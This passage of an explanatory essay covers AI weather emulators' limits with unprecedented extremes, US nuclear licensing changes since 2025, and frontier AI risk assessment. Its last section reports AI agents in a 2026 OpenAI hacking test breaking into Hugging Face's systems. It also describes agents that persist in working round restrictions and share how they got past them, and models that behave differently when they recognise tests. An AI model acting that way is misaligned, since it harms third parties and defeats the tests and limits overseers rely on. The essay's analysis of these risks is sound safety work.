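Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of physics for each box. They need a supercomputer, and simulating 10,000 years in fine detail would take far too much computing. Most AI weather models are neural networks that don't contain these equations. Developers train them on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They usually use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six or twelve hours later, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step.

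Once trained, AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the leading physics-based ones, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). A weather service typically runs an ensemble of about 50 parallel forecasts to see how the weather might develop. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) describes an ensemble with 7,424 members. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) finds that such an ensemble captures extreme heat that 50 members miss. It adds that estimating return periods would require longer runs from more starting dates, because short forecasts of the same summer are not independent samples.

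Climate emulators are learned models that can simulate years of weather in a single run. Less than two years after the National Academies published their advice, Paciorek and Cooley used an emulator called ACE2 to simulate 10,560 years of weather, and they report little difficulty in doing so. Many of the simulated storms exceeded the largest in the 83 years of ERA5 data.

Such a long simulation almost eliminates the statistical problem. For the invented gauge, 10,560 years of data would cut the uncertainty in the shape from 0.15 to about 0.013, and the 10,000-year storm would lie between roughly 270 and 300 mm. Paciorek and Cooley also found that fitting a curve to yearly maxima, the most common method, severely overestimated the rarest rainfall in the wettest places. Fits to only the 499 largest daily values at each location agreed well with direct counts of storms in the simulation. Values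 that large occur about once every 21 years, so an 80-year record would contain only about four.

At 56% of locations, the emulator's rainfall appeared to have an upper limit, whereas earlier studies had generally found none. Those studies may have had to include too many ordinary storms, which distorted their curves, or the emulator, which is known to smooth its output, may make the worst storms too weak. The simulation can't settle this, because more years from the same emulator would repeat any such error. Paciorek and Cooley call it a "critical assumption" that the emulator mimics real weather well, and say more work is needed to show whether emulators are fit for this purpose.

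### Training without the strongest storms

Sun and colleagues tested the assumption for tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. Meteorologists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Nobody can check a forecast of a storm that has not happened, so the researchers created artificial gray swans by removing real storms from the training data.

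They used FourCastNet, a learned weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so from one training set they removed every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This eliminated nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three grades on the hurricane scale, and reduced the data by a quarter. To check whether having less data affected the results, they made another set of the same size by deleting moments at random but keeping the strong storms. Two more sets excluded strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four sets and five on the full data.

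They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5 in ERA5. The models trained on the full data, or on the randomly reduced data, forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones, the storms began to intensify but stalled near the 988-hectopascal threshold, hardly ever falling below 980. When a forecast started from a storm already below the threshold, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

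In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from models trained on complete or randomly reduced data reached Category 5 pressures at some point. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted a Category 3 storm, and nothing in their output indicated that the forecast was unreliable, so a warning based on it could have understated the danger.

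The training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. The models did benefit from training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean. Models trained without western Pacific storms forecast intensification in all 13 test storms there, and performed about as well as the fully trained models on three of them.

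A model can therefore sometimes forecast an event with no local precedent if the training data contain a similar event elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found no sign that it could learn to forecast Category 5 cyclones from Category 1 and 2 storms alone. A cyclone stronger than any in the training period would have no similar event anywhere in the data. If an emulator has the same limitation, its 10,000 simulated years contain little information about such storms, and the accuracy of its return periods still depends on the few decades of real data it was trained on.

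The experiment covers one hazard and one fairly old model, because retraining is expensive. The researchers expect the result to apply to other learned models, which are trained in much the same way, but they describe this as speculation. They also found that standard scores did not reveal the problem, since the models trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones.

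### A dispute about record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied real record-breaking weather instead of deleting data. For each place and month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, land areas outside Antarctica broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times, counting each grid cell and time separately.

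They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The learned models mostly did better on average over the whole year, but the physics-based forecast had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The learned models underestimated temperatures in record heat and overestimated them in record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to "an implicit ceiling" at the extremes in the training data.

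Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison is unfair. The three learned models each produce a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. Such a model would forecast 39, below the record, even if it had the odds exactly right. A physics-based run simulates one possible day and may reach 42. Looking only at days when a record did fall makes such a run look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues knew of this bias and also compared cases in which the forecasts themselves broke the record, with similar results. That check does not remove the difference between forecasting an average and simulating a single possible day.

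Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which give a probability for each outcome. They tested two newer Google DeepMind models, GenCast and FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the learned models' probabilities for record heat had errors 21% and 24% smaller than those of the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned models. Statistical correction, which weather services usually apply to their raw forecasts, reduced these misses to about the same proportion for all three models, but the learned models still gave better probabilities.

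The result depends partly on which temperatures are treated as true. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis are standard reconstructions of the weather, but ERA5 contains 622,799 record temperatures and the operational analysis 795,818, and only 317,268 appear in both. The learned models did clearly better when judged against the operational analysis, on which their developers had fine-tuned them. Against ERA5, the results were mixed. The learned models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin, and even they missed about half of the station records.

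Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have much the same trouble with records, which looks wrong for heat in 2022. But a local heat record is a much easier test than a storm with no precedent anywhere. London broke its heat record in July 2022, yet the training data contain many hotter days in other places, and Sun and colleagues showed that models can use similar events from elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year and accept that their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation.

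Cyclone winds remain a weakness even for the newer models. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN located storms better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms the researchers could compare in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds for much of the forecast period, while the ECMWF ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. An evacuation planner may care most about the storm's track, but an insurer also needs the wind speed to estimate damage.

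### Rare-event sampling and simulated extremes

A forecast starts from today's atmosphere, which may already contain the beginnings of an extreme event. For a hazard estimate, an emulator has to generate extreme events itself, at the right frequency. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, tested this with PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers. They trained an emulator on 100 years of PlaSim weather and had it simulate 50,000 summers too. The emulator's return periods for week-long heatwaves in France and the American Midwest were wrong even for events that occur every decade or so.

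They then combined the two. They ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel and paused them at intervals so that the emulator could forecast which ones were heading towards a heatwave. An algorithm copied the promising simulations and stopped many of the others. Copying makes heatwaves artificially common, so the algorithm gives each copy less weight when it calculates probabilities. With these 400 simulations, the researchers estimated return periods accurately up to 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about 50 years. Extreme value theory, applied to the same amount of data, gave a range up to four times as wide for a 10,000-year heatwave.

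This seems the most promising remedy, because the emulator only helps to choose which simulations to continue, and the physics-based model produces the weather. A poor emulator would waste computing time but would not bias the probabilities. However, PlaSim simulated the heatwaves, and Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how well its extremes match real ones. Physics-based models can be wrong about extremes too. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that nobody can verify these models against climates that have not yet occurred, and that testing an emulator against one establishes "fidelity to the reference, not to Earth".

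Another remedy, suggested by Sun and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, is to add extreme storms simulated by physics-based models to the training data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, propose a way to make some. They adjusted the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until their weather model produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. An emergency planner or insurer could use such a storm as a scenario, but would still have to find out how likely it is. Sun and colleagues also warn that extra storms generated by a learned model may be unrealistic in the same way as its other output.

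Hybrid models keep the physical equations for some processes and use learned components for others. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* describes them as a practical near-term option. They may extrapolate better than purely learned models, but Sun and colleagues say developers still have to show this. FourCastNet violated a basic balance between wind and pressure near the centre of cyclones even when its training data included strong storms. Enforcing that balance might therefore not have fixed its forecasts of unprecedented storms.

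### Who can check the model

*Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes* (2022) warned that studies seldom showed how machine learning models performed at the severities that matter to many users. Developers who judge a model by its average score are unlikely to notice a problem there. Cyclones cover about 0.5% of the globe at any time. If errors were equal everywhere to begin with, a new model with 2% smaller errors outside cyclones and twice the error inside them would still lower the average error by about 1.5%.

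Scores can also mislead when they cover only the area around an extreme event. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast scored 3% to 5% better around cyclones than another learned model, FourCastNet 3, but underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did for about the first six days. Climate emulation has the same problem. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) applied an ocean emulator to conditions of 6,000 years ago and found that further training could improve the emulator's standard scores without improving its performance on this test.

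Some organisations that depend on hazard estimates have begun to examine the models. Most of the researchers on the cyclone study work at the insurer AXA, and France's electricity grid operator, RTE, partly funded the heatwave study. These organisations have access to the models and the expertise to test them. The owner of a single dam is more likely to receive a rainfall figure from a consultant who ran an emulator that somebody else trained. A regulator reviewing the dam could check the consultant's statistics and find a narrow range, such as 270 to 300 mm, but this range would cover only the sampling error, not the chance that the emulator is wrong.

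The regulator could check the emulator by asking for the kind of test that Sun and colleagues ran, in which they trained models without the strongest events. Only someone who can retrain the emulator can run this test, and Sun and colleagues' 25 small models took about 700 days of processor time. The test also doesn't directly show how a model handles storms stronger than any on record, but a model that fails it should not be used to produce a design figure for a dam. Sun and colleagues place the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model can extrapolate.

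Comparing several learned models takes less computing power but gives less protection than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues found that the models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they had trained on the same data, so agreement among them may reflect a common-cause failure. A physics-based model provides a more independent check, and the researchers recommend running both kinds in parallel.

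The National Academies have recommended that the US government set up a Model Evaluation Project before it changes how it estimates probable maximum precipitation (PMP). The project would test whether climate models can produce the extreme storms that PMP estimates depend on, and decide when model-based estimates should replace the old ones. Analysts used learned models mainly for weather forecasts when the Academies made this recommendation, so the project would now also have to decide what evidence to require before accepting an emulator. An error the project missed could affect many of the country's 16,000 high-hazard dams at once.

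## Reactor licensing in the United States since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is beginning to deal with learned models in licensing work while it rewrites most of its rules and loses experienced staff. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the agency to revise its regulations within 18 months, license reactors faster and cut its outside review committee to the legal minimum. The inquiries into Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon had criticised regulators for neglecting remote dangers, but Trump complained in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) that the NRC had tried to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without properly considering the cost.

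### The order and its deadlines

Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. In his order, Trump blames the NRC, which charges applicants by the hour and so, he argues, gains from slow reviews. Before Deepwater Horizon, the offshore drilling regulator had the opposite incentive, because it collected revenue from the drilling it approved. High construction costs also discouraged new nuclear plants, so the reactor figures alone can't show how much of the decline was due to licensing.

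Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. Caps on the agency's hourly fees are supposed to enforce these limits, and the countdown should pause only if the applicant is at fault. The order also gave the NRC until 23 February 2026 to propose its new rules and until 23 November to finish them. The agency has not kept to this timetable. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a list last updated on 12 March 2026, still had 14 proposals awaiting publication. The NRC published the broadest of them on 1 July, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected a final version to reach the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027.

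The government defends the changes partly on safety grounds. Other energy sources also cause harm, such as air pollution, so a rule that prevents a very unlikely reactor accident may lead to deaths if it keeps a coal plant open. This argument is serious and applies to any regulator that counts only the risks of the technology it supervises. It is weaker if new reactors add to fossil fuels instead of replacing them, and the order describes nuclear power as working "in conjunction with" domestic fossil fuel production.

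The order also criticises the NRC's assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. On the same day as its July proposal, the agency proposed dropping the rule that exposure must be as low as reasonably achievable. Even if the NRC has been too strict about routine small doses to workers, that does not show it has been too strict about the rare risk of a meltdown.

Under the order, the NRC's mission includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Congress had already told the agency in 2024 not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. The new mission brings back some of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, though in a milder form, since a regulator can process applications efficiently without being responsible for the industry's growth. But the order also sets a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, and a reviewer who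 asks for another study makes that goal harder to reach.

### Part 53 and the applicant's own PRA

The NRC's older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52 of its regulations, contain many detailed requirements written for large water-cooled reactors. In March 2026 the agency approved an alternative, Part 53, meant to suit any type of reactor. Part 53 is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Congress had asked for such a framework in 2019, with a deadline of the end of 2027. The NRC finished more than a year early, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) points out.

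Under the older rules, PRA mostly supplements the fixed requirements. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that Part 53 makes PRA central to emergency planning, security planning and safety classification, which determines what equipment must meet the strictest standards. Under Part 53, the applicant also proposes the risk measures its design should satisfy. A mistake in classification could have effects like those of Boeing's severity classes, because everyone who later works on a wrongly classified valve would apply the wrong standard to it.

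Total risk estimates from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) have matched the record of past accidents poorly, and new reactor types have much less experience to draw on than old ones. Dave Petti, vice-chair of the NRC's outside review committee, described the difference to the commissioners in June 2026 (NRC, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). He said that an established company had checked its reactor physics software against 100 or 200 measured cases, with every result within 2%, while the developer of a new reactor had about "three and a half" such cases.

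Petti did not think the new developer should have to give up. He wanted reviewers to ask how much harm would follow if the software were wrong, and whether the reactor had enough margin to cope. He said that some current designs differ from their predecessors of 15 years ago because risk analysis exposed a weakness that the designers then fixed. He considered this improvement more important than the numbers. The same was true of the diesel generators at Peach Bottom, but engineers there had years of failure records to work from.

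### A threshold of one in a million

The July 2026 proposal is 553 pages long and combines 17 measures, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Nieh said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism". In the proposal, the NRC acknowledged that some of the changes had not been priorities before the order.

One measure sets numerical limits on which accidents a designer has to consider. The draft guidance sorts them by the frequency of the initiating event:

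| Frequency per reactor-year | Category | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Design basis event | Use pessimistic assumptions and show that the safety equipment copes |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | Beyond design basis event | Use realistic assumptions, count ordinary equipment that still works, and check safety margins |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Not credible | Nothing, unless another rule requires it |

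For the first two categories, applicants have to use the upper end of their uncertainty range, the value they are 95% confident the frequency does not exceed. This rule would have helped at the invented power station, where an analyst with fifty years of river levels guessed that the great flood comes once in two million years. From fifty years without such a flood, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that it comes less often than about once in 17 years. To show by counting alone that the frequency is below one in a million per year, she would need three million years of records without such a flood.

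Nobody has such records, so she has to use a model of rainfall and rivers, and her range will be reliable only if the model is roughly right. The threshold therefore makes the choice of model more important. If the model leaves out the kind of storm that causes the worst floods, she can follow the rule exactly and still discard the flood.

The committee reviewed the proposal in its letter of 24 July, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (ACRS, 2026). It supported the overall approach and thought the thresholds workable, but suggested adding criteria for how much harm an accident would do. If frequency were the only criterion, the analysis would exclude an event expected once in two million years whether it would damage a pump or contaminate a city. The committee also warned that such a broad and fast rewrite could contain contradictions,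 and that removing detailed requirements might introduce new weaknesses.

Its comments on siting show what an outside reviewer can find. The proposal would sort reactors by the radiation dose at the edge of the site if nothing limited the release, and apply lighter requirements to those below 25 rem. The draft guidance called for applicants to consider a loss of cooling, but it was unclear about a surge in the chain reaction with no emergency shutdown, which could have much worse consequences in some very small reactors. Under that guidance, a designer might put a reactor in the group with lighter requirements without analysing its worst accident.

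The committee also disagreed with a statement in the guidance that any plant meeting the older rules automatically has adequate defence in depth. The statement is true of the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC wrote those rules, but a reactor with a different coolant may have weaknesses that the NRC had no reason to consider at the time.

Another measure would let operators use PRA results to approve more changes to their own plants. Each change would have to raise the frequency of core damage by less than 5 in 10 million a year, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the operator of the invented station left the flood out of its PRA, the calculated total would be 2.3 in a million, and the operator could make nearly 200 such changes before reaching the limit. If the PRA included the flood, the total would exceed the limit before the operator made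 any changes.

Operators would also have to show that safety margins and defence in depth remain adequate, which might stop many of these changes. But the committee found little guidance on how to judge this, and recommended that NRC staff closely audit the operators' first decisions. Its members thought decades of outside review had made poor PRAs less likely at existing plants, but new types of reactor have no such history.

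### Evidence from government reactors

In October 2026 the NRC finished the first major change to its reactor rules under the order. Companies that test a reactor in an Energy Department or Defense Department programme can now reuse the data and analysis when they apply for a commercial licence. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the two reactors that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

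Trump's order had gone further, telling the NRC to look only at risks arising from the new use and not to revisit those the other departments had already addressed. Critics of the proposed rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy bodies, feared that it would weaken independent civilian oversight. Some commenters pointed out that the data might be classified and that the departments accept different levels of risk. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency responded by adding a subsection confirming that its safety standards had not changed. The agency also said that the rule does not let it skip an independent review.

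Good test data can show how a fuel or coolant behaves under known conditions, so reusing it is sensible. A demonstration reactor's safe operation is much weaker evidence about rare accidents, just like the invented chemical plant's years without an accident. Petti expected the departments' operating experience to be useful, but told the commissioners that the argument for a reactor's safety has to cover more than that experience.

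### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

Congress gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) legal status in 1957 by amending the Atomic Energy Act. The committee reviews reactor applications and proposed safety standards, and its members are part-time experts in fields such as earthquakes, fuel and materials. It can't stop a licence, and its chairman, Greg Halnon, told the commissioners that it is "not a gate" applicants have to get through. He said the committee reaches its own conclusions but is constrained by the law, the executive order and the commissioners' expectations.

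Proposals to narrow the committee's work predate Trump's order. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) urged the commissioners to direct the committee towards novel and safety-significant issues. Part of the complaint was about timing. Commissioner Douglas Weaver, who had worked for both the NRC and the industry, recalled that the committee's review came at the end of the process and added directly to the time needed for a licence.

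The committee had begun to reform itself before the order and sped up afterward. It now starts its review when the NRC accepts an application, and works in parallel with the agency's staff. The staff check the application chapter by chapter against the rules. Committee members start from the basic safety functions, such as controlling the chain reaction and removing heat, and ask how the reactor would perform each one. They then look for new fuels, coolants or components that could stop it from doing so. This division is useful because a reviewer with a checklist is unlikely to notice something missing from the list.

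The committee has also changed how it screens documents. All the members used to read a document to decide whether the committee should review it. Now one specialist reads it and makes a recommendation, which the others discuss. Halnon said the committee can dismiss five or six documents in a meeting this way. This saves time, but a danger the specialist overlooks may never come up in the discussion.

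Members described a case in which a company wanted to depart from the accepted design criteria for its reactor technology, though no reactor of its kind had operated. The committee objected, but the staff disagreed. Petti thought the idea might be reasonable for a later plant, after the first had proved it. Halnon suspected that some applicants design the reactor first and then adjust the criteria to fit.

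### The November 2026 rule

On 17 November the NRC published a rule that limits the committee to the reviews the agency thinks the law requires, and tells it to concentrate on safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The Vanguard USA (2026) describes the main changes:

| Part of the committee's work | Under the new rule |
|---|---|
| Applications to renew a reactor's licence | The NRC no longer has to refer them |
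| Changes to existing permits and licences | The wording that allowed referral is gone |
| Review of the NRC's safety research every three years | Ends |
| Right to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days | Ends |
| Off-site emergency plans, threat assessment and physical security | Outside its reviews |

The commissioners can still ask for a particular study. The rule also requires the committee to have at least seven members, while the law sets only a maximum of 15. The committee had 12 members five or six years ago and has had nine over the past year.

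The NRC considers the change uncontroversial and issued it as a direct final rule, which an agency publishes without first proposing it. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. Comments also count towards a companion proposed rule, so an objection could delay the change without ending it. The House has passed a bill to write the order's instruction on the committee into law, but the Senate has not yet acted on it.

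Halnon said the rule reflects the committee's mission of advising on new reactor technologies. The focus on novelty suits those technologies, but several of the disasters described earlier involved equipment that looked familiar. Fukushima Daiichi was an old plant, but the scientific evidence about tsunamis had changed. The Federal Aviation Administration treated the 737 MAX as a revision of an existing aircraft. A careful reviewer could call both cases "noteworthy", and one committee member, Craig Harrington, told the commissioners that a familiar component used in a new way may still deserve attention. But somebody has to recognise the new use before the committee will examine it.

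The NRC regards off-site emergency planning as unrelated or only tangential to a plant's safety. During the Fukushima accident, staff had to abandon the official emergency centre. Other American agencies review such plans. Halnon said his committee will follow radioactive material outside the reactor until it no longer endangers anyone. The committee will not examine whether people could evacuate in time.

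The committee has lost its right to a reply within 90 days, which may matter more than the narrower list of topics. Previously, the NRC had to respond when the committee thought a new rule was necessary. Now the commissioners decide whether to ask the committee, which works only if they already suspect a problem.

The agency estimates that the rule will save about $390,000 a year at a 7% discount rate. The reviews it removes would have paid for themselves if they had prevented one accident as costly as the $1 billion cleanup at Three Mile Island every 2,600 years across all American reactors. Nobody can show that they would have prevented such an accident, and ruling it out would also be difficult.

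Opponents of a reactor can also raise a danger by contesting its licence at a hearing. A rule published on 3 November sorts contested cases into three tracks with strict deadlines, usually 18 months for the most complex, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers, a change that would have hurt local groups most.

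### Fewer experienced reviewers

The order also required the NRC to cut staff, though it allowed some functions, such as licensing new reactors, to grow. Staff have been leaving the agency faster than usual, and the White House budget proposal for 2027 would remove nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them.

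This is the critics' most convincing point, because the new rules need more expertise than the old ones. An inexperienced reviewer can check whether a pipe is as thick as a rule requires, but needs to know how reactors fail to judge whether an applicant's own risk measure is suitable or whether its PRA has left something out. Nieh himself told the committee that technical competence and judgement would become very important as the agency moves away from prescriptive rules.

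Deadlines add to the difficulty. The 18-month deadline runs from when the NRC accepts an application, and Petti worried that staff would feel great pressure to accept weak ones. He said some supporting reports amounted to "a plan for a plan". Most current applicants want only a construction permit, so they can leave much of the detailed analysis until they apply to operate the reactor. By then they will have built much of the reactor, and a serious problem will be far more expensive to fix.

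### Language models and the safety document

Developers and regulators hope AI will save some time. The order calls for "emerging technologies" to speed up the modelling, testing and approval of reactors. Language models can now draft licensing documents. In a 2026 demonstration, AI software converted an existing reactor safety analysis into a long draft licence document in a small fraction of the time engineers normally take. Plant operators use AI to sort defect reports, and the NRC is adopting its own AI tools.

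In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object that writing a safety document is part of understanding the risk. An engineer who describes how a plant would survive a flood has to find out where the generators are and how water could reach them. She may discover that the backup batteries are in the same basement as the generators. If software produces a fluent description from older documents, engineers might not check the plant itself.

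Supporters reply that experts check every output. This should catch many false statements, such as a wrong pressure or a reference to the wrong standard. An omission is much harder to spot, because the expert has to think of something that isn't on the page. The FAA's experts, for example, read Boeing's summaries of the 737 MAX software without learning that its most dangerous version had never been fully analyzed.

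The objection applies less to the 2026 demonstration, because engineers had already done the safety analysis and the software converted it to another format. If they understood the reactor when they wrote the original, little may be lost in the conversion. The danger is greater when a company uses a language model to write the first analysis of a new design, because there may be no engineer who has worked through the whole argument.

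Petti complained that members sometimes had to piece together an applicant's safety argument from a thousand-page document. A language model might help to organise such a document, but it could also make a thin analysis look complete. The committee's one good defence against this is to question people directly. Halnon said members ask probing questions to see whether applicants and NRC staff can answer coherently and have anticipated the difficulties. An engineer who had only approved a machine's draft would probably struggle to answer them. This makes the committee's meetings more valuable, though it is trying to hold fewer of them.

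If one defect report in 1,000 describes an early sign of a serious accident, sorting software that labels every report as minor would be right 99.9% of the time and miss all the serious ones. An operator should therefore measure how many of the serious reports the software finds, and have people read a sample of those it labels minor. Even then, a plant has few examples of serious warnings, and the next one may not resemble them.

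A regulator could test whether a language model finds hazards by giving it a safety analysis from which an engineer has removed a known danger. Older studies would make poor tests because the model may have been trained on later reports of what those studies missed, such as the leaking pump seals that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study left out. The test would need a recent design whose weaknesses have not been published. Reviewers would also have to count false alarms, since a model that lists every conceivable failure will include the right one.

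The July proposal may also give learned models a role in the safety calculations. It would let operators change some computer models without NRC approval of each change, if the agency had approved their programme for testing such models. The draft guidance defines modelling and simulation very broadly, and the ACRS suggested stating that it covers PRAs and digital twins, which are computer replicas of real equipment. A learned model could well fit that definition. The committee doubted that the scheme would suit new reactors, which lack the operating experience and test data that established companies could use to check their models. Petti told the commissioners that computational tools alone are not enough and that new designs still need experiments to confirm the results.

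## Frontier AI developers' risk assessments and the 2026 test incidents

A reactor developer must convince the NRC that its design is safe before running the plant, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train, test and release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's safety policy dealt mainly with public releases, but the company never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

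### Capability thresholds

Developers describe their approach to risk in documents called frontier safety policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. A developer typically picks abilities that could lead to great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models during training, before release and afterwards. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Developers usually publish the test results in a report called a system card.

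OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new Astra models might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

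Thresholds let a company act without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which it may have no good way to do. But they measure capability rather than risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a capability is a source of risk, so a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. An inspector who knows how many tonnes of poisonous gas a chemical plant stores still doesn't know how likely the gas is to escape, or how many people live downwind. Similarly, a test may show that a model can find weaknesses in software, but the risk also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

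### Why reactor methods fit AI poorly

The fault tree for the invented power station's diesel had three branches, and repair records could supply a probability for each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why analysts can't easily draw such a tree for a modern AI model. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of values that training has adjusted together, and researchers can explain only a little of how these values work.

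A reactor also has a short list of functions, such as controlling the chain reaction and removing heat, so an analyst can ask what would stop each one. A general-purpose model may write software for one customer and give medical information to another, and its developer can't list every use in advance. Each new use, or new tool the model can operate, may add initiating events that nobody has considered.

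Unlike a diesel generator, an AI agent may keep looking for a way round a restriction that stops it from completing a task. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the analyst's problem to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Repeated attempts also make a breach more likely. If a barrier stops 9,999 out of 10,000 attempts and 20,000 agents each make one independent attempt, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. If that agent can tell the others how it succeeded, they can all get past the barrier.

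Finally, a model may behave differently when its instructions look like a test, whereas a diesel engine runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often their models recognise tests and halt work if the rate exceeds a set limit, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### Two proposals for adapting PRA

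Wisakanto and colleagues keep the logic of probabilistic risk assessment but replace the list of components with a list of the system's "aspects", including what the model can do, what it knows, and what tools and access it has. Assessors work through the list and ask what hazards each aspect could create, so they don't examine only the dangers people already talk about.

For each hazard, assessors trace a causal path from the model to harm in society. They work forward from an ability to where it might lead, and backward from a given disaster to what would have to happen first. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, such as factors of ten, because precise figures would be unjustified. They must record their evidence and assumptions for each estimate. Some evidence comes from tests. For example, if the analysis identifies a way for a model to get at confidential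 data, testers can check how often the model succeeds. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card, which the developer or regulator compares with its limits on acceptable risk.

The bands show the uncertainty without reducing it. If assessors think each step in a hypothetical three-step path to disaster has a probability between 1% and 10%, given the steps before it, the whole path has a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000. They couldn't tell whether the model meets a regulator's limit of one in 100,000. They would still have learned which step to study or block first, and setting such priorities was also the most reliable use of PRA at Peach Bottom.

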